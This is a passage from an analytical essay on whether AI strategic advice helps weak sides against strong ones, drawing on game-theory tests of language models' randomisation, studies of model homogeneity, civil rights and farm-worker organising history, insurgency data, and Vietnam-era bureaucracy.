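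Yang and Zhang also gave models a business problem with the same structure as the choice of approach. A startup and a much larger rival each decide whether to make a luxury product or an affordable one, and the rival wants to drive the startup out. If both choose the same kind of product, the startup earns nothing. It earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury and $15 million if it alone chooses affordable. The startup could guarantee itself an average of $6 million by choosing at random, with a 60% chance of luxury. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead recommended luxury, reasoning that the rival would expect the startup to try for the $15 million and would make an affordable product to stop it. A rival that put the same question to the same model could read that argument, choose luxury too and leave the startup with nothing.

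Newer models have the same weakness. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them on a version of matching pennies in which one player's prize for winning with a particular option varies. That player should pick the option half the time however large the prize is, because a sensible opponent will expect the temptation and guard against it. With the largest prize, the models picked that option in 95% to 99.7% of their replies.

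The models failed despite knowing the theory. Foster read 68 of the replies closely, and in at least 48 of them the model worked out the correct probabilities and then argued for a single choice anyway. One wrote "But since I have to pick one" before taking the tempting option. People aren't obviously better at this, since 96% of the human subjects in an earlier experiment made the same choice. But an opponent can run a copy of a model a thousand times to see what it would recommend, which isn't possible with a human strategist.

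Giving the models a random number generator solved part of the problem. When Foster told them which probabilities to use, the tool cut their average error from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, they had to decide whether to use it, and some mostly didn't. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, used it in only 7% of decisions when the prize was large. An opponent who had studied a sample of earlier answers could still earn about 4% to 14% more than the equilibrium payoff against four of the six models, but had no measurable gain against the other two, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. None of the three commercial models was its maker's strongest, and better models may well use the tool more reliably.

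Two earlier papers suggest that training and instructions both affect how randomly a model plays. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) tested models at rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against an adversary that could query them first, which is very close to a government consulting its opponent's adviser. It found that models were better at randomness before the extra training that turns them into assistants. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models chose more randomly when told in the prompt that random play was the equilibrium, though not consistently.

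### Whether a different model helps

One remedy is to use a different model from the opponent's. How well this works depends on how similar models are, which researchers dispute. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and scored how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with average scores between 0.71 and 0.82.

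Those scores exaggerate the problem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request that expressed clearly different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have made that comparison since antiquity, though, and neither team measured how often people would make it today.

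In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers, such as the name of a tree, and counted exact matches instead of using similarity scores. In 28 of 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. In 18 of the 20 categories with human data, the models' most common answer made up a larger share of replies than people's did. Models that didn't give the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. If strategic advice follows the same pattern, a movement that asks for a less obvious plan may get the one the government's model predicts.

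In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told 16 models that they would earn a reward only if their answer differed from another player's. Two copies of the same model still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 9% for two different models and 4% for two people. Switching models therefore removed most of the agreement above the human rate, but not all of it. Telling a model to list many valid answers and then pick one at random also reduced agreement.

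In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) asked leading models to choose between opposing business strategies. The models mostly preferred standing out over competing as a commodity, helping workers over replacing them, and the long term over the short term. Levina writes that they did so almost uniformly across thousands of simulations, whatever the company's circumstances. A large firm could predict such advice to a small competitor without seeing the competitor's files.

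A shared habit of this kind would hurt the weak side even if nobody tried to exploit it. If both sides ask in general terms for the best approach, and the model tends to recommend one approach over the others, they will tend to get the same answer, which helps the strong side. If their approaches matched in 70% of wars, the weak side would win about 36% of the time, the same as if the strong side had predicted correctly in 70% of them.

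### What secrets and coin flips restore

Two copies of one model can give different advice if they have different facts. Suppose the dockworkers have privately promised the activists that they will strike. The activists' model can build a plan around the promise, while the government's model can only estimate the chance that anyone has made one.

The war figures show how much such a secret could help the weak side. If half of all weak sides lack the refuge and support needed to fight indirectly, and strong sides can tell which ones, the weak side wins about 34% of the time on average. If strong sides can't tell, every weak side that can fight indirectly does so, and the rest fight directly. No weak side chooses at random, but to the strong side either approach looks equally likely. Any approach the strong side picks will match half of the time, and the weak side's average goes back up to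 43.5%. Real strong sides would know something in between, because they can find mountains on a map but would have much more trouble finding out how many villagers would hide a fighter.

Even the wording of a question can make a side's choice harder to predict. When the two options in Foster's game were equally attractive, the models nearly always took whichever one the prompt listed first, so an opponent who didn't know the order couldn't have predicted the answer. This protection largely disappeared when one option had a higher payoff.

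Deliberate randomising is more dependable, and it doesn't require a clever model. The activists can ask their adviser for the right probabilities and then roll a die themselves. A weak side that chooses between the two approaches this way wins 43.5% of the time, even if its opponent has an exact copy of its adviser and has read every conversation up to the roll. It only has to keep the roll secret until the other side has chosen its own approach.

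A choice as large as how to fight a war is hard to keep secret. A side that is training guerrillas, storing food in the hills and building a network of informers will struggle to hide this for a year. Randomising works much better for smaller choices. If activists can block either the port or the central station on Monday and the police can guard only one of them, the activists can pick one at random on Sunday night and tell their members at dawn.

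They also have to accept the result of each roll. Foster showed six models their own earlier choices and asked them to keep choosing between two options with equal probability. Five of them switched options in 80% to 99% of consecutive decisions, which kept the totals even but made the next choice easy to guess. People who try to look random can make the same mistake. If the activists roll the port three weeks in a row and reject a fourth as too obvious, the police can safely leave the port unguarded that week.

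## How new tactics win ground and how opponents learn to counter them

A weak side whose general approach is obvious can still surprise its opponent with a tactic the opponent has never faced, at least until the opponent finds a counter. The best-known study of how this cycle of inventing and countering worked before AI is about the American civil rights movement.

### New tactics in the civil rights movement

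In *Tactical Innovation and the Pace of Insurgency*, the sociologist McAdam (1983) asked why black protest in the United States came in waves between 1955 and 1970. He argued that people without institutional power have to make up for it by inventing new ways to protest. A new technique gives them bargaining leverage until their opponents work out a response, much as a chess player would, and the old imbalance of power returns.

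To test this, McAdam used the *New York Times Index*, a yearly guide with short summaries of the newspaper's stories. He coded every relevant summary for the 16 years and compared the level of movement activity over time with the dates when new techniques appeared. Activity peaked when the movement introduced a new technique and fell once segregationists had found an effective counter. The five techniques in his sequence were the bus boycott, the sit-in, the freedom ride, the community-wide campaign and the urban riot.

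Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, boycotted the city's segregated buses for more than a year, starting in December 1955. The city prosecuted the leaders under an old law against boycotts and went to court to stop the car pool that was getting people to work. A Supreme Court ruling against bus segregation rescued the boycott, but the next three years were fairly quiet. In February 1960, four students in Greensboro, North Carolina, sat down at a whites-only lunch counter and refused to leave. Students in dozens of other cities copied them within two months. Some stores gave in, while others closed their counters or had the students arrested for trespassing.

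In May 1961 the freedom riders rode buses into the Deep South to test whether bus stations were obeying federal rulings against segregation. Mobs in Alabama burned one bus and beat passengers, and the federal government had to step in. Officials in Jackson, Mississippi, responded more cleverly by having police keep the mobs away and quietly arrest the riders as they arrived. The movement next tried to attack segregation across a whole city at once, starting in Albany, Georgia, in late 1961. The riots of the mid-1960s come last in McAdam's sequence, although they barely count as a tactic because they were mostly unplanned.

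### How Albany's police chief prepared

According to Scanlan's *Fight the Power* (2001), Martin Luther King's organisation was looking for a dramatic way to expose racial injustice when it stumbled into the Albany campaign. King's plan, which came from Gandhi, was to get so many people arrested that the jail would overflow and the city would have to negotiate.

Albany's police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had read about King and Gandhi and expected the marchers to try to fill the jail. In *Oral History Interview with Laurie Pritchett* (1976), published by Documenting the American South, he says he had arranged room for 10,000 prisoners in towns between 15 and about 70 miles away. Police booked the marchers in an alley beside headquarters and bused them out of the city, so the local jail never filled. The other towns charged Albany nothing. According to Pritchett, their officials told him "you're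 fighting our battle", because they expected to be next if Albany gave in.

King left Albany in the summer of 1962 without the desegregation he had come for. Filling Pritchett's 10,000 jail places would have taken about half of the city's roughly 20,000 black residents.

Pritchett worked out this counter by doing some reading, and an AI adviser could have suggested it in a minute. But carrying it out took buses, guards, jails and friendly governments in the surrounding area, which the movement couldn't match. An equally good adviser would still have helped the movement by warning it not to rely on filling the jails in a city that had prepared for that tactic.

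The movement learned from this and did better in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963. Organisers chose the city partly because its police commissioner, Bull Connor, was likely to react violently. When they ran short of adult volunteers, they recruited schoolchildren, who did fill the jails. Connor turned dogs and fire hoses on them in front of news cameras. About a week later, business leaders agreed to desegregate lunch counters.

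Pritchett was describing his own success 14 years afterwards, so he may have exaggerated how much of it he planned. Whether Albany was a defeat also depends on the period considered. Wall (2018), in *Settling Down for the Long Haul*, traces the local movement from 1945 to 1995 and finds that it continued long after King's brief involvement.

### How far to trust the peaks and lulls

McAdam's measure is biased in favour of his theory. Reporters like novelty, and one who covers the first sit-in may not cover the fortieth. Olzak and Ryo (2007), in *Organizational Diversity, Vitality and Outcomes in the Civil Rights Movement*, cite research showing that drama, violence and a police presence all make a national newspaper more likely to cover an event. Quiet mass arrests could therefore produce a lull in the Index even if just as many people were marching. But losing coverage still hurt a movement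 that needed to shock the federal government into acting.

Peaks also measure activity rather than concessions. A lull might mean that people were exhausted, or that they had won and gone home. McAdam limits the claim to movements that already have strong internal organisation and face a political system open to challenge. Black churches and colleges had spent decades building that organisation. Without such a base, the 300 activists with an excellent adviser might find the same tactics, but they would have trouble getting 5,000 people to use them.

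### Who invents, and whether variety pays

Wang (2013), in *Tactical Innovation in Protest*, used records of more than 23,000 American protest events between 1960 and 1995 to study where new tactics came from. Events that brought together dissimilar movements tended to combine existing tactics in new ways. Events with more peripheral causes, those with few links to other movements, were more likely to use entirely new tactics. Wang and Sarah Soule later published the research as *Tactical Innovation in Social Movements* (2016).

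AI advice might affect these two kinds of invention differently. An adviser that has read about every movement could suggest new combinations to any group, including those with no contacts in other movements. But isolated groups may invent more because they don't know how protests usually go, and telling them the usual methods could make them less original. This is a guess, because the protest records show only which events went with which tactics.

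Groups can put new tactics into use very quickly. *Get up, Stand up* (Taylor and Van Dyke, 2004) describes how 50 women in California lay down naked in the rain in November 2002, spelling "PEACE" with their bodies to protest a possible war with Iraq. They had organised the protest only the day before. A photograph of it went around the world, but the United States still invaded Iraq four months later.

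Olzak and Ryo used data on 292 national black organisations between 1955 and 1988 to test whether using a variety of tactics brings results. They measured tactical diversity as the chance that two randomly chosen organisations had different main activities. Greater tactical diversity in one year predicted a larger budget the next year for the federal Commission on Civil Rights, which they took as a sign of policy success. Tactical diversity didn't predict more protests, but diversity of goals did, perhaps because new goals attract new people.

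This is weak support for the idea that inventing tactics helps a movement succeed. The budget analysis has only 32 yearly observations, and a commission's budget is a narrow measure of success. The 51 activities on the list include lobbying, mortgage funds and arts festivals as well as boycotts and marches, so a high score mainly shows that the movement was broad. Variety increased as organisations joined the movement until there were 108, then declined, which Olzak and Ryo attribute to competition. They also expected white mob attacks to push the movement to try new tactics, but found no measurable effect.

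Waging Nonviolence's *New data offers insights into the dynamics of nonviolent resistance* (2018) calls tactical innovation a hallmark of successful campaigns, but says little systematic research shows when or how to switch methods. If that is still true, an AI adviser would have few reliable findings to draw on and would have to reason from cases, as human organisers do.

### When insurgents and armies learn at the same time

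In war, the intervals between successful attacks give a rough measure of who is learning faster. Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, studied coalition deaths in individual provinces of Afghanistan and Iraq. They defined a fatal day as one on which hostile action killed at least one coalition soldier in the province. They then fitted the intervals between fatal days to a progress curve, a formula that researchers also use for factory workers and surgeons who get faster with practice:

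*τₙ = τ₁ × n⁻ᵇ*

Here τ₁ is the number of days between the first two fatal days, τₙ is the length of the nth interval, and *b* measures how quickly the intervals shrink. If the first interval is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the tenth interval is 100 ÷ √10, or about 32 days. If *b* is 1, the tenth interval is 10 days, and if *b* is 0, it is still 100 days.

Johnson and colleagues explain the curve as a race in which the insurgents kill more often the further they are ahead of the army. If the army never adapts, the insurgents' lead grows by the same amount at every step, and *b* is 1. If the army cancels each advance almost at once, the lead and *b* both stay near zero. If each step is equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss, the typical lead grows with the square root of the number of steps, and *b* is 0.5. The values of *b* for the actual provinces were spread widely around 0.5,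 with a few above 1.

So two sides that learn equally well don't necessarily stay even. Chance gives one of them a lead in some provinces, and the lead tends to grow. Equal advice could have the same effect, leaving a weak side ahead in some places and behind in others.

But Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a lucky streak and clever tactics produce the same mathematics, so the curve can't show that anyone learned. The sample is also selective, because a province has a curve only if it had enough fatal days. About half of the provinces didn't, including 9 of Iraq's 18. A sceptical blog post, *Predicting insurgent attacks with power laws, oh my*, mocks the theory for ignoring how either side adapted. The published version presents this omission as an advantage.

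More surprisingly, the paper reports that a province's first interval, τ₁, predicted its whole curve. Across Afghan provinces, *b* was close to 0.91 × log₁₀τ₁ − 1.25, so provinces that started slowly sped up most. Predictions from this relation were usually good, and even the worst had the right order of magnitude. Johnson and colleagues suggest that insurgents in different provinces were copying successful tactics used against a common enemy.

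The correlation could also arise without any copying. Putting the second formula into the first shows that every province's 13th interval would be about 23 days, however long its first was. A common limit, such as how many patrols the coalition sent out, could produce that. And because the first interval and *b* come from the same fitted line, an error that raises one tends to raise the other, which creates some of the correlation.

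In Iraq, the intervals between fatal days began to lengthen at about the time of the American troop surge, even though there were more soldiers to target. The surge brought new methods as well as more troops, so it's unclear whether better counters or greater resources caused the change.

### Ukraine and Russia

In the war that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, two technically capable armies have adapted to each other much faster. In the summer of 2022 Ukraine used newly arrived American rockets to destroy ammunition depots far behind the front. Russia moved its depots back, spread them out and learned to jam satellite guidance. The analyst Daniel Patt told the US Congress in 2024 that one type of satellite-guided shell hit its target 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, and 6% of the time six weeks later.

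Other leads lasted much longer. Ukraine had almost no navy left, but it used missiles and unmanned boats to drive most of Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea and reopen its own shipping routes. Russia could see what was going wrong, but it couldn't bring in replacement warships because Turkey had closed the straits to them, and it couldn't build new ones in a few months.

Russia, the stronger side, also innovated. In 2024 it began using large numbers of drones that Ukrainian jamming couldn't stop, and Ukraine fielded large numbers of its own the following year. Both sides invented, countered each other's inventions, and copied what worked, so this war doesn't fit McAdam's picture, in which the weak side invents and the strong side counters.

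Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and again in 2025, despite having about four times as many people. Both sides learned quickly, yet the war remained a long stalemate in which recruits and production mattered a great deal. Cleverness still mattered, since Ukraine would probably have lost much more if it had stopped adapting while Russia continued. Ukraine is also an unusual underdog because foreign aid gave it weapons and intelligence that most weak sides can't get.

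### When to spend a surprise that works once

A weak side with a good surprise has to decide when to use it. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) studies this problem for resources such as double agents, cracked codes and new weapons. Using one risks exposing it, so it may be worth saving for a more important occasion. Britain did this with its double agents in the Second World War. They spent years earning Germany's trust before helping to mislead it about where the D-Day landings would come.

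In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to use the resource whenever the stakes reach a set threshold. He illustrates this with a game in which a die sets the stakes and waiting costs money. A player who acts on every roll makes $7 on average. Waiting for a three or higher raises the average to $8.25, the best result, while waiting for a six leads to an average loss of $3.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model to secret weaknesses in an opponent's computers. A resource's persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if its owner doesn't use it. Its stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work if the owner does. Its value is:

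*V = pG ÷ [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]*

Here *p* is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, *G* is the average gain from using the resource when they do, and *w* discounts future gains. High persistence, low stealth and rare but very large stakes all favour waiting.

Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be anything from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9 and stealth is half of persistence. With a persistence of 0.9, the best policy is to wait for stakes of at least 3, and the resource is worth 6.52. If a skilled adviser helps the opponent find and fix its own weaknesses, persistence might fall to 0.3. The owner should then use the resource at once, and its value falls to 4.05.

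The same formula suggests that weak sides are at a disadvantage regardless of their skill. If a movement has an even chance of surviving the year, the persistence of its secrets is at most 0.5, because it may not be around to use them next year. On the same assumptions, a surprise would be worth 4.52 to the movement, compared with 6.52 to an opponent whose secret has a persistence of 0.9. Good advice may improve the movement's chance of survival, but until it does, the movement has to use its surprises early.

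Better prediction won't necessarily end surprise. Axelrod argued that improved observation may make deception easier, presumably because people who can watch an opponent closely come to rely on its usual behaviour. He also warned that leaders may be most overconfident about their predictions when the stakes are high. Correctly predicting 50 routine marches gives an adviser little evidence about what a protest movement will do on the day it uses a tactic it has been holding back.

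In June 2025, for example, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed aircraft at Russian bomber bases thousands of kilometres from the front. The attack took about 18 months to prepare and came the day before peace talks. Russia was then on guard against a repeat.

### What happens if only the thinking gets faster

Suppose a weak side needs 12 months to find and field a new tactic, its opponent needs 6 months to counter it, and the weak side starts looking for the next tactic only when the last one has stopped working. Each cycle lasts 18 months, and the weak side is ahead for 6 of them, or a third of the time. If both sides do everything ten times faster, the cycle lasts 1.8 months and the weak side is ahead for 0.6 of a month, which is still a third of the time.

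AI advice would mainly speed up the thinking. Training people, buying equipment and getting approval take time however good the plan is. Suppose the weak side takes 12 months to develop a new tactic, 1 of which is fixed in this way, and its opponent takes 6 months to counter it, 2 of which are fixed. If thinking becomes ten times faster, the 12 months fall to 1 + 1.1 = 2.1 and the 6 months fall to 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. The weak side is then ahead for 2.4 months out of every 4.5, or 53% of the time.

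| | Months to find and field | Months to counter | Share of time weak side is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI advice | 12 | 6 | 33% |
| Everything ten times faster | 1.2 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Only thinking faster, with 1 and 2 months fixed | 2.1 | 2.4 | 53% |
| Only thinking faster, with 5 and 2 months fixed | 5.7 | 2.4 | 30% |

In the last row, 5 of the weak side's 12 months are fixed, perhaps because it has to train thousands of volunteers, and its share falls slightly. With these starting times, faster thinking helps the weak side only if the opponent's fixed time is more than half the weak side's. A small group whose tactics need little preparation would gain, especially against an organisation that takes months to act on what it already knows, but a group trying to imitate Birmingham might not.

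The opponent can reduce the gain by preparing before it sees the tactic, as Pritchett did. In the 53% case, a head start of about six weeks on each counter would bring the weak side back to a third. That head start seems achievable if the opponent can ask a similar adviser what the weak side is likely to try. The weak side can respond by working on its next tactic while the current one still succeeds. With 2.1 months to prepare and 2.4 months before each counter, it would have each new tactic ready before the last one was countered, so it would never fall behind as long as the opponent couldn't anticipate its tactics.

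An underdog can be ahead more often and still not win, because each lead may be too short. In the 53% case, each lead lasts only 2.4 months instead of 6, and the Montgomery boycott needed more than a year of pressure. Officials who expect a tactic to stop working within a few months have good reason to wait.

The supply of good tactics may also be limited. If a movement has 20 that could work, it would be ahead for a total of 120 months over 30 years in the original cycle. In the faster cycle, it would use up all 20 in seven and a half years and be ahead for only 48 months.

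## Why small challengers are inventive and large opponents rigid

Opponents eventually counter most tactics, so an underdog needs to keep producing new ones. *Why David Sometimes Wins* (Ganz, 2009) explains why the poor Californian farm workers' union led by Cesar Chavez could do this when richer rivals couldn't. Marshall Ganz spent 16 years with the union and later taught organising at Harvard. He attributes its inventiveness partly to knowledge and partly to commitment and trust. Of these, an AI adviser could supply only the knowledge. Ignorance is likewise only one cause of rigidity in large organisations.

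### Three unions in the same fields

In the early 1960s three organisations were trying to unionise California's farm workers. Growers had defeated every attempt since 1900, often violently. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had set up an organising committee. The Teamsters, then the largest union in the country, already represented 50,000 workers in the state's canneries, packing houses and food plants. Chavez's National Farm Workers Association was a small community group with uncertain funding.

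In September 1965 the AFL-CIO's committee authorised a strike by 800 grape workers, led by Filipinos, who wanted $1.40 an hour. A week later Chavez's association brought 2,000 Mexican workers out on strike and began to turn the pay dispute into a civil rights campaign. The association won support from churches and students, and asked shoppers to boycott Schenley, a liquor company that grew grapes. The next spring, strikers set off on a 300-mile march to the state capital. They were still a week away when Schenley's lawyer phoned Chavez to settle, because the company didn't want the march to end in a national rally against it. The settlement produced the first real union contract in Californian farm labour. The association later absorbed the AFL-CIO's group, became the United Farm Workers (UFW), and had the whole table grape industry under contract by July 1970.

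Ganz compares the choices the three organisations made at the same moments between 1959 and 1967. All three faced the same political climate, so that can't explain why the poorest one won. The other two could also have organised a consumer boycott, since they had members in the cities where shops sold the grapes and no law prevented it. He concludes that Chavez's team had more strategic capacity, meaning the ability to keep devising good strategy. This capacity depends on how much the leaders care, what they know, and how they deliberate.

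Chavez's team saw the union as a calling, whereas Teamster staff, in Cook's summary of Ganz's view, "wanted merely to get paid and do what they were told" (*As Deceivers Yet True*, 2010). Ganz draws on psychological research that found that people who care about a problem concentrate harder on it, take more risks and persist longer.

The team also had more useful knowledge. Its members had ties to farm workers, churches, students and other unions, and could borrow methods from all of them. According to Religion Dispatches' review of the book, *Why David Sometimes Wins*, the rival organisers tended to be older white men from industrial unions who spoke no Spanish and had no experience of Californian farming. One of them insisted that the strike was "not a civil rights movement or a religious crusade".

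Chavez's team argued about strategy regularly and openly, and those who took part then had to carry out their decisions. In the rival unions, senior officials kept tight control. Ganz thinks a group deliberates best when it settles disagreements by negotiating and voting, because a leader's order or a demand for consensus tends to silence the minority, whose ideas the group may need later.

Outside funding made the rivals less likely to learn from their mistakes. A union that depends on its members' dues has to do things its members respond to, but one funded by outside grants can repeat a mistake for as long as the grants continue. Cabrillo College's *AWOC Organizing* records that George Meany, the AFL-CIO's president, withdrew the charter and funding of the federation's committee in July 1961 because he thought the effort had failed. But he did so only after two years, whereas a union that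 depended on dues would have noticed within months that workers weren't joining.

### How far one union's story can be trusted

Ganz was on the winning side and knew the outcome when he wrote. Schuler, in *Strategic Capacity*, notes that researchers often have to infer a group's strategy afterwards from interviews, letters and minutes, and it is easy to find a clever plan behind a success. Ganz says he didn't test the effect of any single factor. He also compares challengers with each other more than with the growers, who were the strong side, so his book better explains which union succeeded than why the growers gave way.

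The workers may deserve more of the credit. According to libcom's review of Frank Bardacke's *Trampling Out the Vintage*, Chavez lagged slightly behind the farm workers' own militancy, which had already produced a wave of strikes between 1959 and 1962.

The union's decline is a useful check, because the same organisation lost its inventiveness after it became much richer. In the late 1970s Chavez made his staff take part in "the game", group therapy in which people attacked each other verbally, which he had taken from Synanon, a drug treatment programme that had turned into a cult. Debate became a test of loyalty, and Chavez drove out many of the people who had built the union. According to Religion Dispatches, the union had 70,000 workers under contract at its height and no more than 5,000 by the time of the review.

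Wells and Villarejo (2004) also found that the union's own strategic choices sometimes mattered more than the political climate. Cook, who worked for the union for ten years, thinks Ganz applies his framework less rigorously to the decline than to the rise. Hostile governors and a long fight with the Teamsters also hurt the union. Chavez's personal reputation collapsed much later, in March 2026, when a New York Times investigation included accounts from two women who said he abused them when they were 12 and 13 (Arce Raya, 2026, *The Cost of Making Cesar Chavez the Face of a Movement*).

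If Ganz is right about the decline of the United Farm Workers (UFW), being an underdog doesn't make a group inventive. The AFL-CIO's committee was weak compared with the growers but stayed conventional, and the UFW became rigid within about 15 years of its first contract.

### What an adviser could have given the Teamsters

The Teamsters eventually tried to copy the UFW's strategy, but Ganz says they never understood it and couldn't reproduce the capacity behind it. An AI adviser could have explained the strategy to them and kept suggesting new moves as circumstances changed, which they couldn't get from copying a rival. It could also have translated their leaflets and told them what a pilgrimage in Lent meant to Mexican Catholics.

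Local knowledge is harder for an adviser to supply. Someone has to find out which foreman the workers on one ranch hate, or whether a priest will let strikers meet in his church, before the adviser can use that information. Workers tell such things to people they trust. The adviser could have told the Teamsters what to ask, but a Teamster with no friends among the farmworkers would still have got fewer honest answers.

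An AI adviser could have improved a group's deliberation by arguing against any plan on request, which is useful where junior staff defer to their bosses. But someone has to ask for the criticism and take it seriously. Chavez had plenty of experienced critics in 1978 and got rid of them. Models also tend to give similar answers, so a group might lose variety in its ideas if its members all consult the same model instead of arguing with each other.

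Motivation matters partly because committed people work harder on a problem. An adviser can make up for a lack of effort, because its answers don't get worse when the official asking is bored. But it can't make anyone walk 300 miles or live on strike pay. Equal advice would therefore have narrowed the gap between the Teamsters and the UFW in general knowledge of tactics, but done little about their differences in trust or commitment.

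That suggests an underdog with deep local ties would keep part of its advantage when its opponent gets the same adviser. Ganz thinks strategic capacity matters most in turbulent conditions, where nobody is sure which actions will work. In a routine pay negotiation, the side with more money may not need strategic capacity.

### Whether easier organising weakens movements

Relying on an adviser might also stop a movement from developing its own capacity. In *Twitter and Tear Gas*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2017) makes a similar argument about the internet, comparing it to the Sherpas who carry oxygen and fix ropes for inexperienced climbers on Everest. Their help gets many more people near the summit, but when a storm comes, the climbers lack the skills that earlier climbs would have taught them.

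In her talk *Online social change*, Tufekci contrasts recent protests with the Montgomery bus boycott. The boycott's organisers secretly copied 52,000 leaflets overnight in a university duplicating room and used 68 black organisations to hand them out. Running the car pool took constant meetings. Today a text message and a database could spread the word and run the car pool. But the meetings taught people to make decisions together under pressure, and the organisers relied on that skill for more than a year.

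Many movements since 2011 have filled a square within days but then been unable to change course, because they had no practised way of making decisions together. Tufekci calls this a tactical freeze. In a passage quoted in Working Library's *Tactical freeze*, she adds that a movement without leaders can't lose them to arrest or co-optation, but has nobody who can negotiate. Large crowds also impress governments less than they used to, because a march organised in a week doesn't show what else the movement can do, as one that took six months did.

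Tufekci's evidence includes hundreds of interviews with protesters in Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013 and a survey of more than 1,000 people who had protested in Cairo's Tahrir Square in 2011. This evidence shows in detail how such movements worked, but it doesn't separate the effect of the tools from other causes. Most of her examples are left-wing anti-authoritarian movements whose members distrusted leaders anyway, and she says the freeze partly reflects their political culture. She also refuses to call the movements failures, because a big march used to come after years of work and may now be the start of a movement.

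Easier organising could also make movements look weaker on average without weakening any of them. Suppose ten movements a decade could once organise a huge march, and five of them won. If the internet lets another 40 organise one and four of those win, the success rate falls from 50% to 18%, but the number of wins rises from five to nine.

The 2019 Hong Kong protests are evidence against a strong version of the argument. The movement had no formal leaders and organised largely online, yet it switched repeatedly between marches, strikes, an airport occupation and consumer boycotts. It forced the government to withdraw the extradition bill that had started the protests, and its supporters won the district elections that November. The protesters still had tactics left when Beijing imposed a national security law the next year and crushed the movement.

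Tufekci's worry applies more directly to strategic advice than to group chats, because advice replaces deliberation. If the 300 activists ask their adviser what to do instead of arguing about it, they may get a better plan but less practice at agreeing on one. That would hurt them if the police took their phones and they had to decide without the adviser. If a movement freezes because nobody can think of a good next step, an adviser would solve that problem quickly, but it would do much less for a movement that can't choose between five good ideas.

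### Why large organisations don't change course

Rigidity has at least four causes. An organisation may not know of a better course. It may know of one but lack the forces, training or doctrine to follow it. Its departments may prefer to carry on as before. Its leaders may not realise that anything is wrong, because their subordinates tell them what they want to hear.

Advice is a good remedy for ignorance. General Lewis Walt, an American commander in Vietnam, later admitted that soon after arriving he realised he did not really understand the war and had no clear idea how to win it. An adviser could have taught him the basics in an afternoon.

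An army can't quickly replace forces that suit a different war, even with good advice. Few of the armies in the wars Arreguín-Toft studied could switch approach easily. An army that learns it needs 20,000 soldiers who speak the local language can't produce them within days. An adviser would help more if the army had asked ten years earlier what to train for. The adviser could also recommend avoiding wars that the existing army can't fight well.

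### Good advice in Vietnam

In the Vietnam War, the United States was the stronger side and had good advice, but didn't follow it. Robert Komer, a former CIA analyst, led the American effort to win over the Vietnamese countryside. He later studied the war for RAND, a research organisation that works for the American government. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, Komer (1972) asks why the United States had achieved so little with almost 550,000 troops at the peak and more than $150 billion.

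Many people had told the government what was wrong. Starting in 1956, a group from Michigan State University suggested ways to fight insurgents. Brigadier General Edward Lansdale reported to President Kennedy in early 1961 that the conflict was essentially a guerrilla war and was going very badly. From 1961 to 1965, a British mission in Saigon passed on what Britain had learned from fighting insurgents in Malaya. Intelligence estimates had been pessimistic since 1950.

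Washington accepted much of this. As early as 1955, official policy emphasized what people later called pacification, which meant protecting villages, reforming land ownership and building a local government that people would support. But neither the Americans nor the South Vietnamese tried it on a large scale until 1967. General Maxwell Taylor, a former ambassador in Saigon, said it was never difficult to decide what to do, but "almost impossible to get it done" in an acceptable time.

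Komer blames the ordinary habits of large organisations. The American army had prepared to fight the Russians in Central Europe, so it looked for big battles in Vietnam and trained the South Vietnamese to do the same. Airmen were eager to show that bombing would work even in this kind of war. Intelligence staffs concentrated on the enemy's large military units, which they knew how to track, and neglected the political network of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. Americans served short tours and left soon after learning the job. The incentives also rewarded conformity. Every agency had a small part in pacification, so none of them championed it.

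A superhuman adviser would probably have given much the same advice as Lansdale and the British, and run into the same habits. Reorganisation did more than advice. In 1967 the Americans put their civilian and military support for pacification under one organisation. Komer thinks the programme contributed to the improvement in South Vietnam's position between 1969 and 1971, though it came late and stayed small beside the conventional war. He helped run the programme and admits that it is hard to be objective about one's own performance. The Viet Cong had also suffered heavy losses in their 1968 Tet offensive, which would have made almost any programme look better.

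Other parts of Komer's account weaken it as evidence against AI advice. Lansdale's report contradicted the much more complacent American military mission in Saigon, and a president had no easy way to tell which was right. An adviser with a long record of being right would be harder to dismiss. The South Vietnamese government was also too weak to carry out much of what its allies proposed, which Komer suspects was the greatest constraint.

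The American presidents may not have been trying to win the war. Komer cites Leslie Gelb's argument that each did the minimum needed to keep South Vietnam out of communist hands, knowing that it probably wouldn't be enough to win. If so, they understood the advice but didn't want to make the sacrifices it required.

Komer describes the underdog in Vietnam as having central control over every part of its war effort, which made it very different from Ganz's argumentative union. But in both cases the people who chose the strategy could get others to carry it out, which Washington often couldn't.

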